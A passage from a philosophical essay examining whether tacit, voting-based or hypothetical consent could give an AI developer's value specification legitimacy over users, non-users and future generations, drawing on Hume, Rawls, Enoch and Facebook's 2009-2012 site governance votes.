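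Two recent defences of tacit consent try to avoid this kind of objection. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as a lawyer might and treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. For example, a restaurant may presume that a diner who orders soup has agreed to pay for it, because practically everyone knows how restaurants work. A developer has no similar basis for presuming that its users agreed to a document most of them have probably never seen, and a user could rebut the presumption by saying that she had never heard of it.

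Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This definition is more plausible for citizens who know what their government does and can protest safely than for AI users who were never asked, who may fail to dissent because they don't know there is anything to dissent from.

A developer could try to fix this by writing the specification into its terms of service, so that everyone who opens an account accepts both, but hardly anyone would read it. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it. If the billion users behaved the same way, between one and two million would open the terms.

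People report reading more than this. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 9 percent of American adults said they always read a company's privacy policy before agreeing to it, and another 13 percent said they often did. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because privacy policies are not software licences, and people may also overstate how much they read. Making terms easier to find would probably not help much. Bakos and colleagues point out that opening a licence is already very easy, and conclude that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding it.

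*Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) examined the terms of 13 platforms and found them so long and difficult that acceptance is better understood as a step people take to get access than as an informed decision. People probably leave updates to the terms unread too, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of the terms of widely used language models. If a company rewrote its specification every few months, even the few people who read it carefully would stop keeping up with it.

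People who sign a contract without reading it agree at most to the kind of terms they could expect to find in it. Someone who signs a gym contract unread can't complain that it requires her to pay every month, because she knew she was agreeing to something and chose not to look. But few people opening a chatbot account would expect the terms to include rules for deciding a stranger's insurance claim.

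An experiment in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) suggests that people accept terms about equally often whether or not they understand them. A high acceptance rate is therefore little evidence of understanding, so not reading the terms remains a problem even when nearly everyone accepts. Participants took a quiz on a privacy policy, and in three of the six versions they could accept the policy whatever their score. In those versions, 96.9 percent of those who showed that they understood the policy accepted it, as did 97.3 percent of those who didn't. The other three versions let people accept only if they passed. The researchers warn against using these results to judge whether requiring a pass makes people less willing to agree, since those who failed couldn't accept. Still, a developer could use a short quiz to find out which of its users had understood the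 main points of a specification, which a click alone doesn't show.

### Facebook's three votes

A public comment period is closer to Chairman Jones's boardroom, because the organisers can announce a plan, explain how to object and set a deadline. Facebook combined comment periods with votes between 2009 and 2012. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, traces the scheme to protests against a change in the company's terms that essentially let it keep using people's information for advertising after they left.

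Facebook (2009) responded by publishing drafts of a set of principles and a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, which replaced almost 40 pages of legal text with fewer than six. It announced 30 days for comments, followed by a vote open to all active users. The result would bind the company only if more than 30 percent of active users voted. The company would still decide which products to launch and when.

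Later changes went to a vote only if they attracted 7,000 comments. According to Engelmann and colleagues, two of eleven proposals did, one of them with the help of a campaign website set up by the privacy activist Max Schrems. When a proposal fell short, Facebook generally put it into effect without a vote. Facebook therefore treated silence roughly as the chairman did, except that it could go ahead despite as many as 6,999 objections.

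Users first voted in April 2009, on the two new documents. The Associated Press reported the turnout in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay, 2009). In June 2012, users chose between the existing policies and revised versions. In December 2012, they voted on further revisions, including one that would end the voting system. Facebook published the June result, and its vice president Schrage (2012) announced the December result in *Our Site Governance Vote*.

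| Vote | Votes cast | Share of active users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | About 0.3% | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 0.04% | 87% for keeping the existing policies | Adopted the revisions |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 0.06% | 88% for keeping the existing policies | Adopted the revisions and ended voting |

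None of the votes came near the threshold of 30 percent of active users. In 2009 that was about 60 million people, or 100 times the turnout. By December 2012 Facebook had 1.06 billion active users, so a binding result required about 318 million voters, more than 470 times as many as took part. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that 30 percent turnout within one week was hard to reach, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*.

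Facebook had its own reasons for ending the votes. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, complained that the comment threshold rewarded the number of comments over their quality. Before the June result, he had also pointed out in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that regulators in the United States and Ireland now audited the company's privacy practices. Facebook replaced the old system with a seven-day comment period and no vote.

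If silence had counted as agreement in December 2012, more than 99.9 percent of users would have supported the revisions, although 88 percent of those who voted opposed them. We can't assume that the silent users opposed the changes either. People who vote on a data policy probably care about it more than most users do, and many of the comments repeated texts that campaigners had written.

Many users had not heard of the vote. Schrage says that the company told them by email and in their news feeds, and that the media covered it widely. But Engelmann and colleagues found many complaints about a lack of notice in 5,269 comments posted around the final vote. Some people had found the email in a spam folder after voting closed. One had spent six days telling friends about the vote and reported that over 99 percent of them did not know about it. Julius Harper, who had helped organise the 2009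 protests, said much the same about the first vote.

Other users presumably knew about the vote and the 30 percent rule, and stayed away because they were happy to let the company decide. They may well have consented tacitly, but Facebook could not tell them from the people who never saw the email. To its credit, it claimed only that the vote was advisory, not that the silent majority had agreed.

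Even if Facebook had publicized its procedure perfectly, it would still have differed from the boardroom in how it treated people who objected. A board member who objects has withheld her permission, so the chairman has to rely on something else if he wants her there on Tuesday. A Facebook user who objected got the same new policy as a user who kept quiet. Simmons does not require that an objection make a difference to the person who objects, perhaps because in his example it so obviously would. But when a company treats people the same whether or not they object, their silence does not give it permission.

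The 589,141 people who voted to keep the old policies also show what is wrong with treating use as consent. Suppose one of them logged in the next morning to look at her sister's photographs. If using the site signifies agreement to its policies, she agreed to the new policies a day after voting against them. A more natural reading is that she still objected but did not want to lose touch with her sister. On Davis's view, her vote would be good evidence against any presumption that she had consented.

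An AI developer could do better than Facebook did by showing a notice inside the conversation that explains a planned change and gives the user a month to object with one click. For changes to tone or other defaults, it could keep the old setting for everyone who objected. Silence after such a notice could be real tacit consent, at least from users who had read it. If a rule had to be the same for everybody, an objector could only accept the change or leave, so whether staying counted as consent would depend heavily on how hard it would be to leave. Non-users would never see the notice, because they have no accounts.

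### Voting and losing

Some theorists think that an outvoted voter consents by taking part in the election, rather than by staying silent. The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. He wrote that it would be odd for someone who voted for Smith to deny consenting to Smith's holding office. He thought the same was true of people who voted for someone else, because they too had joined in an established process for filling the office.

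Simmons replies that an average person registers and votes with little thought about what participation means and no intention of consenting to anything. Voting for Smith usually shows that a person approves of Smith, but approval is an attitude rather than an act of consent. A state could establish and publicize a convention by which voting counts as consent, but Simmons thinks most states have not.

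People also vote in self-defence. Spooner, the abolitionist who denied that the US Constitution was a binding contract, compared the voter to a man forced into a battle where he must kill or be killed. The fact that he fights does not show that he chose the battle. Likewise, a citizen who expects others to use the ballot against her may vote because it is her only protection. This also answers the weaker claim that voting would be pointless for someone who was not prepared to accept the result. She would still have a reason to vote, which is to prevent a result she would have to live with whether or not she accepted it.

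In the last Facebook vote, if taking part meant accepting the outcome, then users who voted to keep the voting system consented to its abolition, while those who ignored the vote did not. If silence also counted as consent, then a user consented whether she voted yes, voted no or stayed away, so her choice could not be a sign of consent.

Davis, by contrast, reads Locke as holding that people give express consent chiefly by seeking to vote, which is how they enter political society. An immigrant who applies for citizenship so that she can vote fits this description fairly well. The 1,000 people in the running case don't fit it, because they didn't apply for anything and the developer wrote to them after drawing their names at random.

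The outvoted voter could have thrown the invitation away without any direct harm to herself, but the developer would have asked somebody else and the system would still have applied to her. If the invitation had stated that participants agree to accept the result, she would have had to make that promise or give up her only chance to vote against the draft. If she can easily stop using the product, losing one vote in 1,000 is a small loss, and a promise made under so little pressure would probably bind her. It would be much harder to hold her to the promise if the system were also going to decide her benefits, because she would then have had a strong reason to vote no whatever the invitation required her to promise.

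## Hume's objections to founding authority on consent

Critics of tacit consent still borrow heavily from *Of the Original Contract*, an essay that the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1748. At the time, the Tories traced the authority of British government to God, and the Whigs traced it to an agreement in which the people had kept a right to resist. Hume answers the Tories briefly, writing that if everything that happens is part of God's plan, then a constable acts by divine commission as much as a king does. He spends most of the essay arguing against the Whigs, drawing on history, what people believe, the difficulty of leaving the country, and the reason we keep promises.

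### Governments that began in conquest

Hume grants that consent played a part in the first governments. People are roughly equal in strength, so no chief could have subdued a multitude by himself, and the first groups must have followed one because they saw some advantage in it. But that agreement is so old, and so many conquests and changes of ruler have followed it, that nobody owes obedience because of it now. Almost every government on record, he says, began in conquest or usurpation. A usurper with a small faction can take over a people a hundred times its size by stopping his opponents from meeting, so that they never learn how many they are. Even his own followers may want him gone, but each hesitates because he doesn't know that the others feel the same.

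The Whigs' favourite counterexample was the Revolution of 1688, after which a parliament gave James II's crown to William and Mary. Hume replies that only the succession changed, and that "the majority of seven hundred" decided it for nearly ten million people. A parliament of seven hundred has one member for about every 14,300 of those people. In the running case, 1,000 people vote for a billion users, or one for every million. The developer would need about 70,000 voters to match the ratio of a parliament that Hume cites as evidence of how little the people were consulted.

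A random sample would resemble the public better than a parliament of lords and landowners did, but Hume's objection could still apply. He accepts that most of the ten million were content with the result, but asks whether anyone left the matter to their choice, and points out that the new government punished people who refused to submit. An AI developer doesn't punish people for disapproving of its specification, but if it would deploy the system whatever most users thought, it has not left the matter to their choice either.

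Defenders of the contract usually reply that their theory is about what would make a government rightful, not how governments arose. Similarly, a theory of property can be correct even if theft is widespread. *Consent by Residence* (Puryear 2019) quotes a version of this reply from Harry Beran, a philosopher who wanted states to ask their citizens for express consent. Beran wrote in 1983 that consent theory is tenable as long as people could create states whose authority over the vast majority rests on consent.

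Hume argues that rulers pay least attention to the people's consent when they are setting up a new government, because the old one has collapsed and armies usually decide what replaces it. Even if Hume is right about states, an AI developer can postpone a launch, so it cannot use lack of time as an excuse for not seeking consent.

Hume concludes from his historical examples that government must have some foundation besides consent. This follows only if some existing governments are rightful, and a philosophical anarchist could accept all his examples but deny that any existing government is rightful. Hume answers that general opinion is the only standard in morals, unlike in astronomy, and that nearly everyone believes subjects must obey. He adds that Henry IV and Henry VII of England had no real title to the throne except election by Parliament, yet never admitted it for fear of weakening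 their authority.

General opinion seems to have moved in favour of elections since 1748. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights makes the will of the people "the basis of the authority of government", and few modern rulers would hide having won an election. But most people probably also believe that they should obey laws they never agreed to, so they don't seem to think each person's duty to obey depends on her own consent.

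### Subjects who think they owe allegiance by birth

In his second argument, Hume says that a person can give tacit consent only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. People born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth. Since they don't think they have a choice, staying can't count as tacit consent.

Hume imagines a usurper who drives out the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years with such discipline that nobody rebels. The prince then returns with a foreign army, and the people are overjoyed. If living quietly under a ruler counts as consent, they consented to the usurper as much as to the prince. Their joy doesn't give the prince his title either, because they welcome him in the belief that he already has it.

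The same distinction applies between neighbours. Suppose a woman opens her gate every morning for a man who she believes has a right of way across her field. She isn't giving him permission, because she doesn't think he needs it. If it turns out that he had no right of way, he can't claim that she had been consenting all along.

Puryear replies that a person need not know that she is consenting if others could reasonably expect her to know it. In an example he adapts, the host of a party announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. A guest hears this, gets absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. She owes the money, even though she forgot the announcement and never meant to stay so late. Puryear thinks citizens are in a similar position. Educated adults know that they submit to a foreign government's authority when they travel,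 and they can easily infer that they submit to their own government's authority by staying in their own country.

But a traveller may know only that the local police will apply the local laws to her. She would expect the same if hijackers had forced her plane to land there, so her expectation does not show that she thinks she has agreed to anything. Citizens also have not heard an announcement like the host's. Puryear himself accepts that it is reasonable to doubt whether ordinary people believe they become full members of a state by staying in it as adults.

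Of the five people in the running case, the person born later is closest to Hume's subjects. If the system has helped to assign school places since before she was born, she may think of its values as she thinks of the length of the school year, as something adults settled long ago. She might well approve of them if a pollster asked. Hume describes how people obeyed a conqueror out of fear, and how later generations willingly accepted his descendants because they thought long possession had given the family a right to rule. If approval of a specification rises from 80 to 95 percent over thirty years, some of the increase may have the same cause.

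### The peasant and the sleeping passenger

Hume then argues that some people who do think about leaving their country have no free choice to go, such as a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives "from day to day, by the small wages which he acquires." He writes that we might as well say a man on a ship freely consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, even though someone carried him on while he was asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

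Some rulers have also forbidden people to leave. Under the emperor Tiberius, a Roman knight faced a criminal charge for trying to flee to the Parthians. Hume thinks a prince could reasonably ban emigration if so many subjects were leaving that the country might empty, and he expects readers to agree that such a ban would not cancel everyone's allegiance. A consent theorist can reply that it would, since a state that forbids people to leave can hardly treat staying as a sign of agreement.

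Hume allows one convincing case of tacit consent, in which a foreigner settles in a country already knowing its ruler, government and laws. The closest AI equivalent is a user who compares the specifications of two systems and moves to the one she prefers. She has a real choice and knows what she is choosing, but she chooses only for herself.

The ship example is less decisive than it looks, because people can bind themselves even when the alternative is death. Pomona College's *Hume on Consent* (2024), a course handout, pairs it with a passage from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. A dangerously wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon is bound by his promise, but a man who promises to pay a robber is not. Hume thinks the promises themselves are not very different, and that we judge them differently because of the public interest. Presumably, the public benefits when surgeons can rely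 on their patients' promises but suffers when robbers can rely on their victims'.

Beran defended consent theory with similar examples, two of which Klosko (1991) restates in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*. A patient with a fatal illness must promise to follow a hospital's rules to be admitted, and an innocent woman charged with murder must promise an expensive lawyer a large fee. Both promises are binding, and Beran argues that being able to make them leaves people freer, because it gives them an option they would otherwise lack. A citizen with a real right to emigrate could likewise bind herself by staying, even if leaving would be very hard for her.

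Beran also wanted people to be able to leave a state without leaving home, by seceding. As Webb (2006) explains in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, Beran reasoned that only a person's own consent can make her a member of an association, and that a state is an association, so a region whose majority wants to leave should normally be free to go. Webb objects that a parent can't end her duties to her child by withdrawing her consent, and that we would need some reason to think citizenship is different. Secession would also help rather few people because, as Klosko points out, a dissenter would have to live among others who wanted to secede and be willing to consent to the new state.

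Klosko's main objection is that the hospital did not make its patient ill. If one of its agents had infected him with a virus that only this hospital could cure, and it then demanded half his income for life, his promise to pay would be void. In Klosko's view, a state that tells an eighteen-year-old to consent or emigrate is like a hospital that infects its patient, because it creates her problem in order to get her promise.

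We can test Hume's ship example in the same way. If sailors pull a drowning man out of the sea and he promises to work for his passage, he owes them the work, but he would owe nothing if he made the same promise after the captain had paid to have him kidnapped. In either case, any obligation would come from his promise and not from his failure to jump overboard.

Puryear answers Hume's ship example differently, starting with a story from Locke. A man wakes in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see. He is glad to be there, so he stays voluntarily even though he could not leave. Puryear thinks most people in liberal democracies likewise want to live where they do. He guesses that fewer than one in ten Americans would rather live elsewhere but are unable to leave.

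He may be right that most people stay willingly, but people can stay willingly without consenting. Suppose the host at Puryear's party locks the doors and then announces that anyone who stays past ten must pay. A guest who knows about the locks has not agreed to pay by staying, even if she is enjoying herself. If she thinks the doors are open, she may well have agreed, because as far as she knows she could refuse by going home. Staying can express consent only if the person believes she could have refused, and Hume's peasant knows that he can't.

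### When someone else has removed the alternatives

A ruler might protest that he did not make the peasant poor or close other countries' borders. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, examines whether consent is valid when a third party has removed the alternatives. In his main example, a man threatened with a beating pays his attacker to leave him alone, and the attacker has no right to the money. But if the man hires a bodyguard instead, he owes the fee, even though he would never have hired one without the threat.

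Enoch explains the difference by arguing that people always consent to one thing rather than another. The victim agreed to pay the attacker rather than take a beating, but he never agreed to pay rather than be left in peace. Which comparison matters depends on what he is entitled to, and from whom. The attacker has a duty to leave him in peace, but the bodyguard has no duty to give him a world without attackers, and may treat the threat as he would a natural disaster.

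This changes if the bodyguard and the attacker are working together, because the victim is then entitled to peace from both. Enoch allows for cases in between, such as a bodyguard who makes little effort to stop the threats because they are good for business. He also considers an attacker who orders the victim to pay a bystander. If the bystander knows about the threat, he should take the money only to keep the victim safe, and return it once the danger has passed.

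Enoch's account creates a problem for Beran's right to emigrate. If people are naturally free until they consent, as Locke holds, the peasant is entitled to keep living in his village without a ruler. By staying, he may have chosen obedience over exile, but he has never chosen it over being left alone. The ruler can rely on the peasant's choice only if the ruler already has the right to expel people who refuse, and consent was supposed to be the source of such rights. Locke would answer that the founders gave the government this right when they put their land under it. But according to Hume's history, very few governments acquired their land from owners who freely agreed.

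None of Enoch's cases involves AI, but his test applies easily to a worker whose employer requires her to use a particular system, and who accepts the developer's terms to keep her job. If the developer had no part in the pressure, it is in the bodyguard's position, and her acceptance can permit whatever she understood the terms to cover. The developer could not rely on her acceptance if it had paid the employer to remove every alternative so that the staff would have to accept. If it discovered that the employer was illegally threatening anyone who refused, it would resemble the bystander who knows about the threat. It should use the acceptance of workers who accepted only to keep them out of trouble, for instance by keeping their accounts open without training on their conversations.

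### Three kinds of exit from an AI system

A person might escape an AI system's values by switching to another system, using none, or avoiding the decisions other people make with it. Someone can have one of these exits without the others. The table assumes that the two voters are also users, and that no employer or public office requires any of the three users to use the system.

| Person | Switching to another system | Using none | Escaping others' decisions |
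|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Yes, if a good rival exists | Yes | Only where those who decide offer another way |
| Outvoted voter | Yes, if a good rival exists | Yes | Only where those who decide offer another way |
| Unasked user | Yes, but she doesn't know she has a reason to | Yes | Only where those who decide offer another way |
| Non-user | Has nothing to switch from | Already uses none | Only by finding an insurer that works differently |
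| Person born later | Depends on which systems survive | Hard if schools and employers expect her to use one | Probably the least likely of the five |

Switching AI systems is like emigrating, and it has a similar limit. Puryear quotes Simmons's remark that everyone has to live in some state, and that all states make the same core demands. If every major developer adopted the same rule about political topics, for example, the outvoted voter could switch systems and still face the rule she had voted against.

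A person who objects to the values of AI systems can avoid them in her own conversations by not using any system, but how much she loses depends on how much she relies on them. Someone who occasionally asks for a recipe loses almost nothing. A translator whose competitors all work three times as fast with AI may have to use it or give up her trade, which puts her closer to the position of Hume's poor peasant, who has no real choice to leave his country.

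Neither of these exits helps the non-user, who already avoids the system, but her insurer could give her an exit by letting her choose a human assessor. Klosko's test would then help us judge what her choice meant. If human assessment remained as quick and careful as before, a customer who chose the AI system would have consented to it. But if the insurer had cut its staff until a human decision took a year, so that customers would give up and accept the system, it would have created their difficulty to get their agreement.

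Klosko discusses a political precedent for a right to refuse without leaving, proposed by Michael Walzer. Young people would choose between full citizenship, with conscription, and life as "resident aliens at home", who could never vote but would fight only in an emergency. Klosko accepts that this choice would not be coercive. But Walzer still expects people who refuse citizenship to obey the law, so Klosko concludes that at least some political duties must come from something other than consent. An opt-out from AI decisions would be similarly incomplete. A woman could insist that a human assess her claims and still live in a town where the AI system had influenced the newspapers, house prices and school syllabus.

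### Whether a promise to obey adds anything

Hume's last argument would apply even if everybody had consented. He divides moral duties into two kinds. Instinct moves us to perform some, such as caring for our children or pitying the unfortunate, before we think about their usefulness. Others go against our instincts, and we accept them because we have learned from experience that society could not survive without them. He puts respecting property, keeping promises and obeying the government in the second group.

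The consent theorist says that we have to obey the government because we promised to. Hume asks why we have to keep our promises, and thinks the only good answer is that people could not trade or deal with one another safely if nobody did. But people also could not live together without laws and judges, which are useless unless people obey them. The needs of society therefore support obedience directly, so there is no need to derive it from a duty to keep promises that rests on those same needs.

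One reply is that two duties can have the same ultimate source and still work differently. We owe a promise to a particular person. In an example of Enoch's, someone who promises a friend to look after her children owes this to the friend and not to the children. The friend can release the promisor, who could also have declined to make the promise. The usefulness of promising explains why debts bind people in general, but it doesn't explain why Anna owes £50 to Ben and nothing to Carl, which depends on what she promised. Similarly, society's need for government may explain why people should obey some government, but not why they should obey this one.

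A practice may also be useful because it lets people refuse. We could defend the rule that surgeons must ask their patients before operating on the grounds that patients who can say no are safer and more willing to see a doctor. A surgeon who accepted this defence would still have to ask, even when an operation seemed beneficial. So even if all duties rest on the needs of society, society may need a rule that people with power over others must ask before using it. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, argues from a Lockean position that people's interest in having a state does not by itself justify the state's exercise of power.

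Hume could answer that a society survives when patients refuse operations but not when everyone may refuse to obey the law. This is a serious point about government but a much weaker one about AI systems, because societies managed without them until a few years ago.

### Long possession and the needs of society

Hume bases the duty to obey on society's need for government instead of on consent. He argues that we have to obey some government because society could not otherwise exist, and that we normally owe obedience to the one already in place, though he admits that this second point is often uncertain. A ruler whose ancestors have governed for many ages has the best claim, even though the first of them probably seized power by force. Hume says the same is true of houses and land, because every title to them rests on fraud or injustice if we trace it back far enough.

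Similarly, under English law, someone who has openly crossed a field for twenty years without force or permission can acquire a right of way across it. Hume thinks present possession counts for even more in government than in private property, because changing a government causes so much disorder. But rulers can lose their claim, and he describes the Stuarts, the royal family removed in 1688, as justly expelled.

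On this account, people would have a duty to respect an AI system's values only if society needed them to, and the 800 approvals would not create that duty. It would apply equally to approvers, outvoted voters and non-users. This argument can be made for the few rules that have to be the same for everybody, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons, but not for most of a specification, since several systems with different values can exist side by side. Hume was also explaining the authority of magistrates, who protect the weak from the strong, which a system that drafts letters does not do.

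That could change if courts, hospitals and benefit offices all came to depend on one system. Switching it off might then cause the sort of disorder Hume feared, which would give him a reason to tell people to put up with its values, whoever had written them and however anyone had voted. A developer could gain this claim to deference simply by making itself indispensable, which seems a bad thing to reward. Hume thought possession mattered because replacing a government is dangerous, so a hospital that could change systems in a week would have little reason of this kind to defer to the one it had. To help avoid owing deference to a supplier, public bodies should therefore keep a working alternative.

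Hume would see some value in the vote. He describes the people's consent as the "best and most sacred" foundation of government wherever it really exists, and the approver may really have given hers. A vote could also settle which of several drafts everyone should treat as the common standard, just as inheritance settled which prince people should obey. But a regulator's decision could do that too, and settling the standard would give the outvoted voter the same reason to respect it whether 800 people had approved it, 501 had, or nobody had been asked.

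## Hypothetical consent and what people would have agreed to

An unconscious patient arrives at a hospital and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for this, but she can't give it. They treat her anyway, and would probably justify it by saying that she would have agreed if she had been conscious. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would give under specified conditions, whether or not she ever gives it. An AI developer might find the idea attractive because it requires no vote and could extend to non-users and people born later as well as to a billion users.

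What a patient would have wanted plainly matters. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) compares two unconscious patients, one of whom is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Neither can communicate, and we can suppose survival would be equally good for both. Enoch isn't sure whether the doctors may treat the Christian Scientist, but he is sure that treating her is harder to justify than treating the other patient. The obvious explanation is that she would have refused.

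The specified conditions can involve more than being awake. In another of Enoch's examples, a man is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a bystander who can't warn him in time holds him back. The man would have agreed if he had known the bridge was unstable. Some philosophers go further and say that people who reject the state's authority would accept it if they were rational. Imagining that the patient is awake or that the man knows about the danger leaves their own values in place, but imagining someone as "rational" may replace her judgement with the philosopher's.

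### Dworkin's objection

In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", not even a weak one. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) gives an example. A homeowner who agrees to pay a man $25 to weed her garden owes him the money once he has done it. If he weeds it without asking and then demands $25 because she would have agreed, she owes him nothing, even if he is right that she would have.

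Dworkin grants that the reasons a person would have agreed to a rule may be good reasons for holding her to it. But then those reasons justify the rule, and her hypothetical agreement adds nothing. If a developer says everybody would accept a ban on helping people make biological weapons, its real argument is that such weapons could kill millions. A user who wanted to dispute the ban would have to answer that argument, however she would have voted.

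Likewise, a developer that knew exactly which users would have voted yes would be in the gardener's position with any of them who had not actually voted yes.

Enoch turns these points into a dilemma. If hypothetical consent is meant to show that a person has exercised her will, it fails, because she has not. If it is instead meant to show that she has good reasons to agree, we can state those reasons without mentioning consent.

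### How Kant and Rawls test laws and principles

Dworkin was criticising John Rawls, but Rawls's argument did not depend on imaginary people making binding promises. Neither did that of Immanuel Kant, who used the idea of a hypothetical contract much earlier.

Kant argued in a 1793 essay on theory and practice that the original contract need never have taken place. He treated it as a test for lawmakers, who should ask whether a whole people could have agreed to their laws. Hereditary privileges for a ruling class fail this test, and so does a war tax imposed on some landowners but not on others in the same position. An equal tax passes, even if people think the war unnecessary. Kant thought that citizens should regard a law that passes as just, even if they would probably refuse it when asked.

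In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, talents, religion or aims in life, so they can't tailor the principles in their own favor. Rawls doesn't claim that real citizens must obey because these imaginary people agreed. Stark quotes his statement that there is "no political obligation, strictly speaking, for citizens generally", and points out that he relies instead on a natural duty to support just institutions.

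Rawls didn't write about AI, but his test is easy to apply to a value specification. The people choosing the rules would not know whether they will own the developer, use its system every day or depend on an insurer that uses it. They might well let the system decline to write satirical poems, since people can write their own. They would be much less likely to accept a rule that let it turn down insurance claims without giving a reason or a chance to appeal to a person. The developer could run this test without asking anybody. A specification could fail it even after winning 800 votes, if most of the voters expected to pay lower premiums and never make a large claim.

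### Justifying a rule without obliging anyone

Stark defends this use of hypothetical consent. She accepts Dworkin's point that it cannot create obligations, but thinks theories like Rawls's don't need it to. She distinguishes justifying a principle from obliging particular people to follow it, and argues that hypothetical consent only justifies the principle.

Stark's examples show that someone can accept an authority as legitimate without being obligated to obey it. An American can regard Canada's government as legitimate without having to obey Canadian laws on military service. Someone could accept that the Pope's authority is legitimate and still choose not to subject herself to it. By "legitimate" Stark means that the principles or institutions are justified, which is weaker than having a moral right to enforce them. In her view, a state may force people to follow justified rules only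 if those people are also obligated to follow them, and that obligation must come from something other than hypothetical consent.

Dworkin could reply that hypothetical consent adds nothing even to the justification of principles, because ideal people would choose the principles for being just. Stark answers that, for Rawls, principles are just because people would choose them under fair conditions, much as the result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins. She argues that a society needs this kind of standard when its members disagree about religion and the good life, because it can't base its principles on one group's moral outlook. A critic can still ask who decided which conditions are fair, since a thinner veil of ignorance might produce different principles.

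If the specification passes such a test, then on Stark's account the outvoted voter and the user who was never asked have the same reason to accept it, and that reason doesn't depend on the vote. The voter's refusal doesn't prove the specification unjustified, because she may have skimmed it or voted for her own advantage. But passing the test doesn't oblige her to follow the specification or give the developer permission to impose it on her. The 800 approvals don't show that the specification passes the test, since real voters know who they are and may approve a rule because it benefits people like them.

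Rawls and the philosopher Thomas Nagel both suggested that a society whose principles everyone has reason to accept comes as close as possible to a voluntary one. Stark thinks this is misleading. If surgeons operate on a patient against her will, she has not had the operation voluntarily, however good her reasons for having it were.

Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, complains that since Dworkin's attack, contract theorists have concentrated on justification and avoided asking what binds us. Fox argues that hypothetical consent can bind a person through her practical identity, her understanding of who she is. If her core principles commit her to a rule, breaking that rule damages her self-understanding. An outvoted voter who thinks of herself as fair might feel bound not to trick the system into putting her ahead of others. But she would be holding herself to her own principles,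 which gives the developer no claim on her.

### Enoch on having the say and keeping one's commitments

Enoch defends hypothetical consent by distinguishing sovereignty, or having the last word, from nonalienation, or living by one's own deep commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes protect nonalienation but can never replace sovereignty.

To show what he means by a deep commitment, he adds an unconscious patient who is terrified of needles. Like the Christian Scientist, this patient would have refused the transfusion, yet Enoch thinks the doctors may treat him. Rationality doesn't explain the difference, because we can suppose that both patients would drop their objections if they were fully rational. Enoch argues instead that the anxious patient probably sees his fear as a nuisance he would like to lose, whereas the Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she is,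 so giving her blood would be a kind of attack on her. What people would have agreed to therefore matters most when the imagined conditions bring out the commitments they identify with and filter out feelings they would rather not have.

To illustrate sovereignty, Enoch describes how his daughter, worried about his health, sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but if he insists, the decision is his. She can't settle the matter by saying that he would have chosen differently under other conditions, because he has a right to the choice he actually makes.

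Enoch also has an answer to the complaint that hypothetical consent does no work. He sets out the argument in steps:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have agreed to it.
2. She would have agreed for certain underlying reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons.
4. Her hypothetical consent therefore does nothing to justify it.

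Enoch is willing to grant the third step but denies that the fourth follows. A substance's solubility depends on its physical structure, but solubility can still explain what the substance does in the body, because several different structures would have had the same effect. Likewise, the patient might have agreed because she loved life, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctors need to know only that she would have agreed, not why. Enoch admits that this reply works less well for claims about what someone would accept if she were rational, since we may then be asking what good reasons there are.

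His account gives a developer a reason to find out what its users care about, even if it never asks for their consent. A system that respects a user's pacifism treats her better than one that keeps trying to talk her out of it. But a developer that polls 1,000 other people might estimate that she has an 80 percent chance of approving the specification and still not know whether it offends her deepest beliefs. The developer can also ask her, since she is awake, unlike the patient.

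The outvoted voter has already refused. Her reasons matter for nonalienation, because a refusal based on religious conviction deserves more weight than one based on irritation at an 84-page document. The developer couldn't tell from a ballot with only two boxes which kind of refusal hers was. Her reasons don't matter for sovereignty, because her refusal is enough if the decision was hers to make.

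Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent cannot justify political authority, which is largely about who gets to decide. A dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if its policies suited everyone's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent also cannot justify letting an AI system decide who receives disability benefits, though a company can reasonably consider what users would want when deciding how long its chatbot's answers should be.

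### Estlund on people who ought to agree

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund proposes a different version, which he calls normative consent, based on what people ought to agree to. In his example, a flight attendant is trying to help the injured after a plane crash and tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be under her authority if he agreed, but he refuses, which is wrong because people need his help. Estlund argues that Joe can't escape her authority by acting wrongly. A threat can void someone's consent, and he thinks the wrongness of a refusal can void the refusal too, so that Joe has the same duties as if he had agreed.

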